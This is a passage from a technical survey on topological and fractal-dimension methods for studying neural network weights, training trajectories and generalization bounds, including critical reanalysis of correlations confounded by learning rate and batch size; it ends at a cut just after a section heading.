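Giving networks the outputs of fixed circle filters alongside the raw pixels also sped up training, by a factor of 2 on MNIST and 3.5 on SVHN. Klein-bottle filters helped less than circle filters but more than random ones. In *Topological Deep Learning* (2021), fixed Klein-bottle filters performed similarly to or better than a selection of Gabor filters, a standard family of edge and line detectors. The choice of Gabor filters was somewhat arbitrary, so this comparison does not show how much the topology contributes.

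Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also proposed the length of the longest H1 bar as an indicator of generalization. It was 1.27 for networks trained on SVHN and 1.10 for those trained on MNIST, and the SVHN networks transferred better, with 54% accuracy on MNIST. But two datasets are too few to establish a relationship. The two researchers also found a link between bar length and test accuracy over the course of training, but many quantities change as training proceeds, so training time is a confounder that could produce the link by itself.

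### Mapper and its dependence on the lens

Much of this work also uses Mapper, a method for visualizing a cloud as a graph. The researcher picks a lens, a function that assigns one or more numbers to each point, and covers its range with overlapping intervals. Mapper then clusters the points whose lens values fall in each interval. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge connects two nodes when their clusters share at least one point.

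*Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) illustrates this with points scattered around a circle. The lens is the horizontal coordinate, and the intervals run from 0 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. The left and right intervals each contain one arc, and the middle interval contains two separate arcs, at the top and bottom. Clustering turns these four arcs into four nodes that connect in a ring, so the graph preserves the loop. Without clustering, the middle interval would be a single node, and the graph would be a line of three nodes.

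The lens and the intervals affect the graph as much as the data do. *Any Graph is a Mapper Graph* (2024) proves that, with a suitable lens and cover, Mapper can produce any graph from a finite dataset. One of its constructions is contrived, because the lens takes values in the desired graph, but another uses a lens with values in ordinary three-dimensional space. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson used the two directions of greatest variation (the first two principal components) as lenses, partly because these "often gave the best-looking graphs". A circle in a Mapper graph is therefore more convincing when a barcode confirms it, as on MNIST.

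The same researchers describe their Mapper graphs of VGG16 differently in two papers. VGG16 is a network with 13 convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its first layer had too few filters to analyze. One paper describes the primary circle as the dominant structure in every later layer except the last. The other describes only the first two analyzed layers as exactly a primary circle, with more complex patterns after that. Both report unfamiliar patterns in deeper layers, such as a bullseye or crossing lines, which may indicate that those layers detect more complicated features.

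### Neurons followed through training

Mapper can also show how neurons move during training. Gabella (2019), in *Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, recorded each neuron's incoming weights many times and combined the recordings into one cloud. A layer of 100 neurons recorded 50 times, for example, would give 5,000 points. He used the distance from the origin as the lens, so that the graph would show where neurons separate as their weights grow.

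His simplest network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons, no biases, and all weights initially zero. On MNIST, the ten output neurons first moved together and then split repeatedly, until each digit had its own branch. The splits corresponded to what the network could do. For instance, it mostly mistook nines for sevens until the branches for those two digits separated. This is direct evidence of a link between shape and learning, although the output weights for two digits must differ before the network can tell the digits apart.

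The hidden layer's 100 neurons ended in only 12 branches, which Gabella interprets as an indication of the layer's effective capacity. Ballester and colleagues note that a similar term, the layer's "real expressiveness", is loose. Hidden neurons that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so in exact arithmetic they would never separate. Rounding errors or some other numerical asymmetry must start the branching, and the number 12 may depend on such details. Gabella leaves the cause of branching open and says that longer training could produce more branches.

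He then started a network with two hidden layers from random weights with a standard deviation of one millionth. The output layer again formed ten branches, but the neurons of the first hidden layer spread out along what looked like a smooth surface. The weight patterns changed gradually across the surface, for example from a 1 to a 3 to a 0. The surface looked much the same for different random starting weights.

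Mapper turned this surface into a tree when the lens was distance from the origin, but into a dense grid when the lens was the first three principal components, so the tree was partly a product of the lens. Some of the connectedness is also automatic, because each training step moves a neuron only slightly, which keeps its successive positions close together. The informative parts of such a graph are when the branches split and which neurons are grouped together.

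### Correct labels compared with random labels

In a preprint, Gogulapati tested whether the shape of a cloud depends on what the network learns. He trained the clothing network from the introduction under three conditions: with correct labels, with labels shuffled once, and with labels reshuffled every epoch. He trained one network per condition for each of five seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the batches. Among the 15 networks, those with the same seed could therefore differ only because of their labels. The networks whose labels were reshuffled every epoch stayed at 10% accuracy, the rate of guessing.

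He sampled up to 128 neurons per layer and computed barcodes at 22 checkpoints. For the main comparison, he scaled each neuron's weights in the third hidden layer to length 1 and averaged H1 total persistence over training. The average was 4.36 with correct labels, 2.74 with fixed random labels and 2.58 with changing random labels. Correct labels gave the highest value in all five seeds.

With only five seeds, the statistical test could not have found this significant. If the labels had no effect, each seed's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sign patterns. The most extreme result is for all five differences to have the same sign, which happens in two of those patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for the seven planned comparisons raises it to 0.4375. The test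 would have needed at least six seeds to reach significance without the correction, or nine with it.

The consistent direction suggests a real difference in that layer, but the result does not hold across the whole network. In the fourth hidden layer, the averages for correct and fixed random labels were almost equal, at 5.22 and 5.13, and by the end of training their order had reversed, at 4.62 and 6.03. Higher H1 persistence is therefore not a general sign that a network has learned something meaningful.

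These clouds also lack a recognizable shape like the circle of edge filters. At the end of training, the third-layer clouds under correct labels had about 128 loops on average, but the longest bar was only 0.17 long, compared with an average distance of 1.35 between neurons. Under fixed random labels, the clouds had about 170 loops, and the longest bar was only 0.07 long. The difference in total persistence comes from many short bars, which are hard to interpret individually.

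### Topology compared with ordinary measurements

The same third-layer clouds also differed in effective rank, which estimates how many directions a cloud spreads into. It was 110.8 with correct labels and about 119 in both random conditions. The difference in loops might result from this difference in spread. One could test this by comparing the real barcodes with those of random clouds that have the same distances or singular values, much as Girrbach and colleagues compared trained weights with shuffled ones, but Gogulapati did not run such a control. The clouds also still depend partly on the choice of coordinates, because rescaling neurons in the previous layer changes them even when each neuron's weights are scaled to length 1.

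Gogulapati tested whether topology helps to predict a network's training condition from its first five epochs. One classifier used 1,090 topological features, and another used 94 ordinary ones, including weight norms, distances between neurons, singular values, loss and gradient size. A third used both sets. Each classifier learned from the 12 networks from four seeds and classified the three networks from the remaining seed. He repeated this for every seed.

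| Features | Networks classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Topological | 9 of 15 | 60.0% |
| Ordinary | 10 of 15 | 66.7% |
| Both | 9 of 15 | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy, so the topological features appear to carry some information about the labels. They did not improve on the ordinary features, although the difference between 60.0% and 66.7% amounts to one network. With 12 training examples and more than a thousand features, a classifier could easily fail to show a modest benefit.

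The two random conditions were also hard to tell apart in the first five epochs. During the first epoch they are equivalent, because the changing labels have not yet changed. After five epochs, both groups still had a loss of 2.303, the value for guessing evenly among ten classes. A classifier that always recognized networks trained on correct labels and guessed between the two random conditions would average 66.7%, the same score as the ordinary features. By epoch 50, the networks with fixed random labels matched about 30% of them, while those with changing labels remained at 10%. A test at epoch 50 with many more seeds would be more likely to show any benefit from adding topological features.

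## The fractal dimension of a training trajectory and its link to generalization

A weight cloud describes one layer at one checkpoint, while each point in a training trajectory is a whole network. Since 2020, researchers have proved upper bounds on the generalization gap that grow with the geometric complexity of the trajectory. The bounds contain a term that nobody knows how to compute for ordinary training, so the practical evidence consists of correlations between measured complexity and measured gaps.

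### Why a simpler trajectory gives a smaller bound

Suppose the loss on any single example lies between 0 and B. For one network chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its average loss on n random examples can fall below its expected loss on new ones. For N networks chosen in advance, the chances of failure add up at worst. With probability at least 1 − ζ, none of the N gaps exceeds

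B √((log N + log(1/ζ)) / (2n)).

With B = 1, ζ = 0.05 and n = 54,000, the size of Gogulapati's training set, the limit rises only from about 0.005 for one network to about 0.012 for a million, because it depends on N only through its logarithm.

A continuous path contains infinitely many networks, but nearby ones behave similarly. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant L, a move of length δ in parameter space changes the loss on any example by at most Lδ. One can then cover the path with N balls of radius δ, with fewer balls needed for a simpler path. Bounding the generalization gap at the balls' centers and adding 2Lδ gives a bound for every point on the path.

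The number N of balls of radius δ needed to cover a set grows roughly as (1/δ)^D as δ shrinks, where D is the box dimension. Halving the radius doubles the number for a line segment and quadruples it for a filled square. The dimension need not be a whole number. The Cantor set, made by repeatedly removing the middle third of every remaining interval, needs 2 pieces at scale 1/3, 4 at scale 1/9, and so on, so its dimension is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63.

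Since log N is about D log(1/δ), the dimension D replaces the number of parameters in classical bounds. With δ = 0.01, covering a unit-sized region of Gogulapati's 1,501,770-dimensional parameter space gives a bound of about 8, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. A two-dimensional set gives about 0.011, before adding 2Lδ.

Hoeffding's inequality requires networks chosen independently of the training data, but training uses that data to choose the trajectory. Every bound of this kind therefore needs a second term for the dependence between the trajectory and the data.

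### Heavy-tailed noise and the Hausdorff dimension

*Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues, 2020) starts from the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Earlier measurements suggested that this noise can be heavy-tailed, with many small movements and occasional very large jumps. A tail index β between 0 and 2 measures how heavy the tails are. At β = 2 the noise is Gaussian, and below 2 its variance is infinite.

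They modeled training as a continuous random process driven by such noise. In two or more dimensions, a path made of this noise alone has Hausdorff dimension β. The Hausdorff dimension resembles the box dimension but allows covering pieces of different sizes. Jumps lower the Hausdorff dimension because the path skips the space in between, leaving tight clusters separated by gaps. If the model is right, a trajectory through the space of millions of parameters has a Hausdorff dimension of at most 2, and heavier tails should go with a smaller generalization gap.

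The proof needs four main assumptions:

- The loss is bounded and Lipschitz.
- Near the minimum that training reaches, the trajectory behaves like a particular kind of random process (a decomposable Feller process), which links its dimension to the tail index.
- The trajectory is regular enough, in a sense called Ahlfors regularity, for its Hausdorff dimension to determine how many balls cover it.
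- The data and the trajectory depend on each other only weakly, with a constant M that limits the dependence. Şimşekli and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify in practice.

They tested the idea on VGG networks with 4 to 19 layers and 1.3 to 20 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates and batch sizes. The gap between training and test accuracy rose with the tail index estimated from the last epoch. The 4-layer network had far fewer parameters than the others, but a much higher index and a larger gap. This supports the idea that parameter count is the wrong measure of complexity. But the experiment measured tails, which indicate dimension only if the random-process model holds. Some estimates also exceeded 2, which is impossible for a tail index. The researchers attribute this to their estimator.

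### The PH dimension and how to estimate it

Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, removed the random-process model and the Ahlfors regularity assumption by estimating the dimension directly from the points. They used the H0 lifetimes of a finite set, which are the edge lengths of its minimum spanning tree. The weighted lifetime sum E_α is the sum of these lengths, each raised to the power α. The persistent homology dimension, or PH dimension, is the smallest α at which E_α stays below some fixed limit for every finite sample from the set. An earlier theorem shows that it equals the box dimension for any bounded set, so it can replace the Hausdorff dimension in the bound. The bound still depends on the Lipschitz assumption and the constant M.

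The estimator works as follows:

1. Sample n points at random from the saved part of the trajectory.
2. Compute their H0 lifetimes and the sum E_α.
3. Repeat for larger values of n.
4. Fit a straight line to log E_α against log n, and call its slope m.
5. Report α/(1 − m) as the dimension.

The formula comes from the spacing between points. If n points fill a D-dimensional set evenly, neighbors are about n^(−1/D) apart. The tree has n − 1 edges of about that length, so E_α grows like n · n^(−α/D), which is n^(1 − α/D). The slope is therefore m = 1 − α/D, and solving for D gives D = α/(1 − m).

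This holds for two simple sets when α = 1. On a line segment of length 1, evenly spaced points from end to end always have a spanning tree of total length 1, so the slope is 0 and the dimension is 1. On a filled unit square, a k-by-k grid has k² − 1 tree edges of length 1/(k − 1), which add up to k + 1, or roughly √n, so the slope approaches 1/2 and the dimension approaches 2. Getting close to 2 takes many points. The estimate is 1.93 when the slope is measured between 100 and 10,000 grid points, and 1.99 when it is measured between 10,000 and a million.

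The theory proves only that E_α cannot grow faster than about n^(1 − α/D). It might grow more slowly on random samples, in which case the estimate would be too low. Birdal and colleagues set α = 1 and assume that the true dimension is above 1. With this α, the estimate is wrong for the Cantor set, whose dimension is about 0.63. A large sample from it has a spanning tree of length close to 1, so the slope is close to 0 and the estimate is close to 1.

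On simulated heavy-tailed processes in 128 dimensions, whose true fractal dimension is known, estimates from samples of 100 to 1,500 points tracked the true values with a slight upward bias. This check is useful, but the simulated paths were the kind of fractal that the theory assumes.

### What a dimension means for a finite run

A real training run visits finitely many points, and any finite set has dimension 0, because once the covering balls are smaller than the shortest distance between two points, shrinking them further does not increase the number needed. Şimşekli and colleagues join successive points with straight lines to obtain a continuous path, but a finite chain of segments has dimension 1 whatever the network learned. Only an idealized process that the run is supposed to approximate can have a more informative dimension.

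The estimator therefore measures how the spacing of points changes over the available sample sizes. The same difficulty affects fractal dimensions elsewhere in science. In *Estimating fractal dimensions*, Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues (2023) explain that the limits in the definitions cannot be taken with real data, so researchers fit a slope over a finite range. They note that such estimates once led to incorrect claims that the whole climate system has a dimension of about 3. It is safest to read an estimated PH dimension as a description of how the last few hundred or thousand steps cluster.

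### The first correlations with the generalization gap

Birdal and colleagues trained AlexNet (an early convolutional network), a 9-layer convolutional network and two fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the learning rate and batch size, and estimated each trajectory's dimension from the last 1,000 training steps for AlexNet and the last 200 for the others. A lower dimension generally went with a smaller generalization gap.

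They summarized part of the result with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of network pairs that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, it was 0.933, 0.357 and 0.733 at batch sizes of 64, 100 and 128, so the correlation was much weaker at the middle batch size. The learning rate can also affect both the dimension and the gap. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, later found that hyperparameters do confound the correlation.

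Birdal and colleagues also tried to lower the dimension during training by adding the estimated dimension of a sliding window of recent steps to the loss of a small convolutional network. Over ten trials on CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose at several learning rates, with the largest gains where ordinary training converged poorly. The penalty may therefore have helped by improving convergence rather than by reducing the generalization gap.

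### A distance based on losses

The remaining Lipschitz assumption is a serious problem for neural networks. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, note that the constant L for a fully connected network typically grows exponentially with depth, which can make the bound useless. They removed the assumption by replacing the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two parameter settings w and w′ with

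ρ(w, w′) = (1/n) Σ |ℓ(w, zᵢ) − ℓ(w′, zᵢ)|,

where ℓ(w, zᵢ) is the loss on training example zᵢ. Suppose one checkpoint has losses 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 on three examples, and another has 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Both average 0.3, but the distance between them is 0.2/3, or about 0.067, because the comparison goes example by example. A small distance now guarantees similar training losses by definition.

The new distance ρ is also zero between parameter settings that compute the same function, such as those related by ReLU rescaling. Because different points can be at distance zero, ρ is called a pseudo-metric. However, the dependence term is more complicated, since the data now determine both the trajectory and the distance used to measure it.

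The bounds in this line of work share a common form, which Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, use to organize them. For the fractal versions, it says that with probability at least 1 − ζ,

G ≲ B √((dim(W) + I + log(1/ζ)) / n).

Here G is the largest generalization gap anywhere on the trajectory W, measured in loss, and dim(W) is the trajectory's dimension. The symbol ≲ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The bound means that the gap is small if the training set is large and the trajectory is low-dimensional and contains little information about the particular training examples.

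The term I, the total mutual information between data and trajectory, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which their dependence can raise the probability of any joint event, compared with its probability if they were independent. If training ignored the data, I would be 0. If there were k equally likely datasets and the one used could always be identified from the trajectory, I would be log k. If the data were continuous and could be recovered exactly from the trajectory, I would be infinite and the bound would be vacuous, however low the dimension.

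For their experiments, Dupuis and colleagues trained each network until it was near a minimum, ran 5,000 more steps, and computed the dimension of those steps. They did this for a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes. The loss-based distance gave higher correlations in every setting they tabulated:

| Network and data | Kendall's coefficient, Euclidean distance | Kendall's coefficient, loss-based distance |
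|---|---|---|
| 5-layer, California housing prices | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 7-layer, California housing prices | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 5-layer, MNIST | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 7-layer, MNIST | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

A granulated version of the coefficient compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter and then averages the results. The advantage of the new distance on this measure varies a great deal between tasks. It raised the coefficient from 0.16 to 0.62 for the 7-layer housing networks, but only from 0.81 to 0.84 for AlexNet.

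### Lifetime sums and magnitude for discrete training

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with the mismatch between fractal theory and finite runs by dropping the dimension. Their first bound uses the weighted lifetime sum itself, which is well defined for any finite set of steps. For α between 0 and 1, the largest gap on the trajectory is at most

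2B √(2 log(1 + K·E_α) / n) + 2B/√n + 3B √((I + log(1/ζ)) / (2n)), with K = 2(2L√n/B)^α.

The constant L now refers to whichever distance the researcher picks, and for the loss-based distance it is simply 1.

The case α = 1 shows why a spanning tree can replace a count of balls. Let k be the largest number of trajectory points that are all more than δ apart. Balls of radius δ around these points cover the trajectory, because any uncovered point could be added to the set. A tree that joins only these k points is at least (k − 1)δ long. Routing it through other points can at best halve its length, so k is at most 1 + 2E₁/δ. Setting δ = B/(2L√n) gives the expression inside the logarithm.

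If every distance on the trajectory grows tenfold, the lifetime sum E₁ also grows tenfold, but the dimension stays the same. E₁ cannot exceed the total length of the path, so shorter steps tend to make it smaller. The bound depends only weakly on E₁. With B = L = 1 and 50,000 training examples, raising E₁ from 10 to 100 raises the first term from about 0.038 to 0.043. The theorem therefore does not imply a strong correlation between E₁ and the actual gap, so whether there is one has to be tested empirically.

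The second bound uses magnitude, which measures the effective number of distinct points at a chosen scale s. Each point a receives a weight β(a), and the weights solve the equations

Σ_b e^(−s·ρ(a, b)) β(b) = 1, one equation for each point a.

The magnitude is the sum of the weights. For two points at distance r, it equals 2/(1 + e^(−sr)), which is close to 1 when the points nearly coincide at scale s and close to 2 when they are far apart. In larger sets, some weights can be negative. Andreeva and colleagues use the positive magnitude, which sums only the positive weights, because this is the version they could prove a bound for.

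Both bounds still contain the mutual information I, and Andreeva and colleagues know of no way to compute it for such trajectories. The bounds therefore cannot give a numerical guarantee on a particular network's generalization gap. The survey by Leroux and colleagues describes later bounds that replace I with an assumption about the stability of training.

The experiments used larger and more varied architectures than before, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and graph neural networks, which process nodes and their connections. Each run took a network with high training accuracy and trained it for 5,000 more steps, usually with Adam, an optimizer closely related to AdamW. The grid again had six learning rates and six batch sizes. The gap was the worst test error during those steps minus the final training error.

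The table gives the granulated coefficients for the loss-based distance. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and GraphSAGE and GatedGCN are graph networks whose inputs were MNIST digits represented as graphs of image regions.

| Network and data | PH dimension, learning rate varies | PH dimension, batch size varies | E₁, learning rate varies | E₁, batch size varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | −0.67 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
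| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| GraphSAGE, MNIST | −0.28 | −0.26 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.97 |

For both transformers, the PH dimension ranked networks well when only the learning rate changed, but mostly in reverse order when only the batch size changed. A single coefficient over the whole grid can be fairly high despite these reversals, as it was for ViT (0.61). The lifetime sum had a positive coefficient in all eight comparisons, and positive magnitude at scale √n gave similar results. The PH dimension did better on trajectories from plain stochastic gradient descent, so some of its failure may be specific to Adam.

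The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of summary. With Euclidean distance, E₁ for ViT also had the wrong sign when the batch size varied, at −0.31. This may be partly because whole transformer trajectories take too much memory to store, so Andreeva and colleagues first projected them into fewer dimensions. But the loss-based distance also measures how much the training losses fluctuate from step to step, which Euclidean distance does not. Comparing E₁ with the average size of those fluctuations would show whether the spanning tree adds anything, much as comparing neural persistence with weight variance did for single layers.

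### Extension to diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. At each stage, a neural network estimates the score, which indicates how to change the noisy image to make it more probable. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues, 2025) splits the error of this estimate into a training error, a term for how well the training images represent the true distribution, and a score generalization gap, which is the difference between the denoising loss on new images and on training images. This gap has the same form as the gap for a classifier, so the lifetime-sum and positive-magnitude bounds carry over if the denoising loss is bounded.

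They trained diffusion models with Adam on pictures of butterflies, pictures of flowers and MNIST digits, again varying the learning rate and batch size. In their plots for butterflies and flowers, the gap clearly increases with E₁ and with positive magnitude. On MNIST, the pattern for E₁ was less clear, possibly because some of the models had not converged.

Dupuis and colleagues also tracked a simpler quantity, the batch size times the average squared length of the gradient over the last 200 steps. It correlated very well with the gap on butterflies and flowers, and it behaved much like E₁ throughout. Computing it requires neither distances between checkpoints nor a spanning tree.

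## Testing the trajectory dimension for confounding by hyperparameters

The evidence linking a trajectory's dimension to the generalization gap comes from networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes. Both hyperparameters affect the trajectory and how well the network generalizes, so either could produce the correlation by itself. Tan and colleagues found that the correlation often disappears, and sometimes reverses, when they control for the learning rate.

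### How the learning rate can move both quantities

Near a minimum, a single parameter w behaves roughly like a marble in a shaking bowl. If the bowl has curvature h, the gradient is hw plus noise from the random batch, and each step gives

w ← (1 − ηh)w − η · noise.

The pull toward the bottom balances the noise when the variance of w is about ησ²/(2h), where σ² is the variance of the noise. Since σ² is roughly proportional to 1/b for batch size b, the variance of w is roughly proportional to η/b. Quadrupling the learning rate η therefore doubles the typical distance between sampled points.

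Doubling every distance does not change the PH dimension, but the learning rate also changes how the points are arranged. In the bowl, the correlation between w and its earlier position decays over about 1/(ηh) steps. With h = 1, that takes 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.005 and 10 steps at 0.1. Over 5,000 steps, the run with the lower learning rate therefore visits about 25 unrelated positions, and the other visits about 500. A slowly winding path and a scatter of points can easily give different dimension estimates. Real networks have many curvatures and less regular noise, so we cannot use this model to predict which estimate will be higher.

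The learning rate is a possible confounder because it also influences which minimum training reaches, and so how well the network does on new data.

### Repeating the grid experiments

Tan and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiments by Dupuis and colleagues with the same networks, datasets and grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes. They trained every network with plain stochastic gradient descent at a constant learning rate, using ten seeds per setting for the fully connected networks and one for AlexNet. They trained each classifier until it reached 100% training accuracy, then ran 5,000 more steps and estimated the dimension from those steps. A classifier's gap was therefore essentially its error rate on test pictures.

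The table gives each quantity's Spearman correlation with the generalization gap. This is the ordinary correlation between their ranks. The parameter norm is the length of the final parameter vector.

| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Parameter norm | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-layer, housing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7-layer, housing | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
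| 5-layer, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7-layer, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

For the seven-layer MNIST networks, the Euclidean dimension has a correlation of 0.78 with the gap, as the theory suggests. But the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which a person sets before training, has a correlation of −0.98 with the gap. These two correlations imply that the correlation between the dimension and the ratio lies between about −0.64 and −0.89. The dimension therefore tends to fall as the ratio rises, and any quantity that correlates this strongly with the ratio will also correlate with the gap.

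On the housing data, the ratio correlates only weakly with the gap, although learning rate and batch size could still matter separately. The parameter norm correlates with the gap more strongly than either dimension in every row, but the correlation is positive for housing prices and negative for classification. A quantity can therefore rank networks very well within one experiment and still fail as a general measure.

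The AlexNet result contradicts the earlier work, in which the loss-based dimension had a strong positive correlation with the gap. In the new experiment, several networks with high learning rates had very high loss-based dimensions and small gaps. Tan and colleagues could not explain the difference, and with one seed per setting, it is hard to know how repeatable the result is.

Dupuis and colleagues used the granulated coefficient to reduce the influence of hyperparameters, but the one hyperparameter that differs in each comparison can still affect both the dimension and the generalization gap. For the seven-layer MNIST networks, the ratio itself has a granulated coefficient of −0.91, slightly stronger than the Euclidean dimension's 0.88 and the loss-based dimension's 0.90. A high granulated coefficient therefore does not show whether a quantity measures generalization or only reflects the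 hyperparameters.

### Partial rank correlation

A partial correlation measures whether two quantities are still correlated after one subtracts what a third quantity predicts about each, leaving the residuals. Tan and colleagues took the networks with a given batch size, fitted the dimension and the gap as functions of the learning rate, and correlated the residuals.

Six invented networks, ranked from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest), show how different the answer can be:

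| Learning rate | Rank of dimension | Rank of gap | Residual of dimension | Residual of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 6 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Low | 6 | 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| High | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| High | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Spearman's coefficient for all six networks is 0.83. But the learning rate predicts a rank of 5.5, 3.5 or 1.5 for both quantities, and once these predicted ranks are subtracted, the residuals of the two quantities are exactly opposite, so the partial correlation is −1.

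Something similar happens in the housing data. For the seven-layer networks, the loss-based dimension has a correlation of +0.67 with the gap over the whole grid, calculated across networks that share a seed but have different hyperparameters. Among networks with batch size 200, the partial correlation is −0.82, which mostly reflects differences between networks that share their hyperparameters but have different seeds. Someone who trained ten of these networks, changing only the seed, and kept the one with the lowest dimension would probably have picked one of the worse ones.

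Each batch size has 60 networks, from six learning rates and ten seeds. The table gives the partial Spearman coefficients at the smallest and largest batch sizes:

| Network and data | Distance | Batch size 32 | Largest batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-layer, housing | Euclidean | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 5-layer, housing | Loss-based | 0.06 | −0.65 |
| 7-layer, housing | Euclidean | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 7-layer, housing | Loss-based | 0.37 | −0.82 |
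| 5-layer, MNIST | Euclidean | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 5-layer, MNIST | Loss-based | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 7-layer, MNIST | Euclidean | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 7-layer, MNIST | Loss-based | 0.82 | 0.30 |

On MNIST, the relationship holds at batch size 32 but mostly disappears at 256, so confounding by the learning rate explains only part of the original correlation there.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether each partial correlation differed from zero. Across the four kinds of fully connected network and six batch sizes, the p-value was below 0.05 in 8 of 24 cases for the Euclidean dimension and in 17 for the loss-based one. They suggest that the loss-based dimension may therefore be the better measure. But 7 of those 17 correlations are negative, all on the housing data. Because the sign of the correlation changes between tasks, the loss-based dimension is little use for judging a network whose test performance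 is unknown.

### The conditional-independence test

A simple regression can miss part of the learning rate's effect. If the gap first falls and then rises as the learning rate increases, for example, a straight line leaves some of that curve in the residuals, and they can correlate because of it. Tan and colleagues therefore also used conditional mutual information, which does not assume any particular shape:

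I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log [ p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ].

Here X is the dimension, Y is the gap and Z is the learning rate. The sum is zero exactly when X and Y are independent at every learning rate, which means the dimension does not help predict the gap once we know the learning rate.

An estimate from a finite sample is rarely exactly zero, so the test needs a null model. Tan and colleagues shuffled the values among networks trained with the same hyperparameters and recomputed the sum many times. This preserves the effect of the hyperparameters but removes any further link between the dimension and the gap. If the original sum is extreme compared with the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence.

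On the housing data, the test rejected independence in 20 of 24 cases. On MNIST it did so in only 4 of 24. The results for the seven-layer MNIST networks show how the two methods can disagree:

| Batch size | Euclidean: partial correlation | Euclidean: p-value for independence | Loss-based: partial correlation | Loss-based: p-value for independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
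| 76 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 121 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 166 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 211 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

At batch size 121, the loss-based dimension has a partial correlation of 0.69, but the second test does not reject independence. Either the regression left some of the learning rate's effect in the residuals, or the second test failed to detect a real relationship.

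Tan and colleagues accept independence when the p-value is above 0.05, and conclude that the observed relationship is not directly causal in these settings. That conclusion is too strong, because a test can fail to reject independence for lack of data. With six learning rates and ten seeds, even an ordinary correlation test would miss a true correlation of 0.2 within each learning rate about three times in four. Conditional mutual information is harder to estimate, because it requires estimating a whole distribution from ten networks.

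Noise in the dimension estimate also makes a real relationship harder to detect, because comparisons between seeds rely on small differences in that estimate. Tan and colleagues trained some networks for 15,000 steps after convergence and estimated the dimension separately for each third of those steps. For the five-layer MNIST networks, the average Euclidean estimate changed by less than 1% between thirds, but the rank correlation between estimates from different thirds was only 0.45 to 0.65.

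One could also object to controlling for the learning rate at all. If a higher learning rate reduces the gap by lowering the dimension, then controlling for the learning rate removes most of the evidence for that mechanism. But differences in dimension between seeds should still affect the gap, and a large enough experiment could detect this effect. The MNIST results do not rule it out.

Rejecting independence does not establish causation either. On the housing data, the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the batches, and each of these could affect both the dimension and the gap without one affecting the other.

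### Starting from random labels

Tan and colleagues also ran two experiments with the learning rate fixed at 0.01 and the batch size at 128, so neither could be a confounder. In the first, they trained networks until they fit randomly labeled training data, then trained them on the correct labels. This technique, from Liu and colleagues (2020), produces networks that fit the correct labels but do worse on new data than networks trained from an ordinary random start.

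If the dimension measures generalization, it should be higher for the networks that started from random labels. It was higher for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with both distances, but lower for the five-layer MNIST network and a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Each comparison used 20 or 30 seeds.

These failures matter more than a weak correlation would, because a measure computed without test data would be useful for comparing networks that have the same architecture, hyperparameters and training accuracy but generalize differently. In two of the three settings, the dimension ranked such networks in the wrong order. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that explains why AlexNet was the exception.

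### Changing the width

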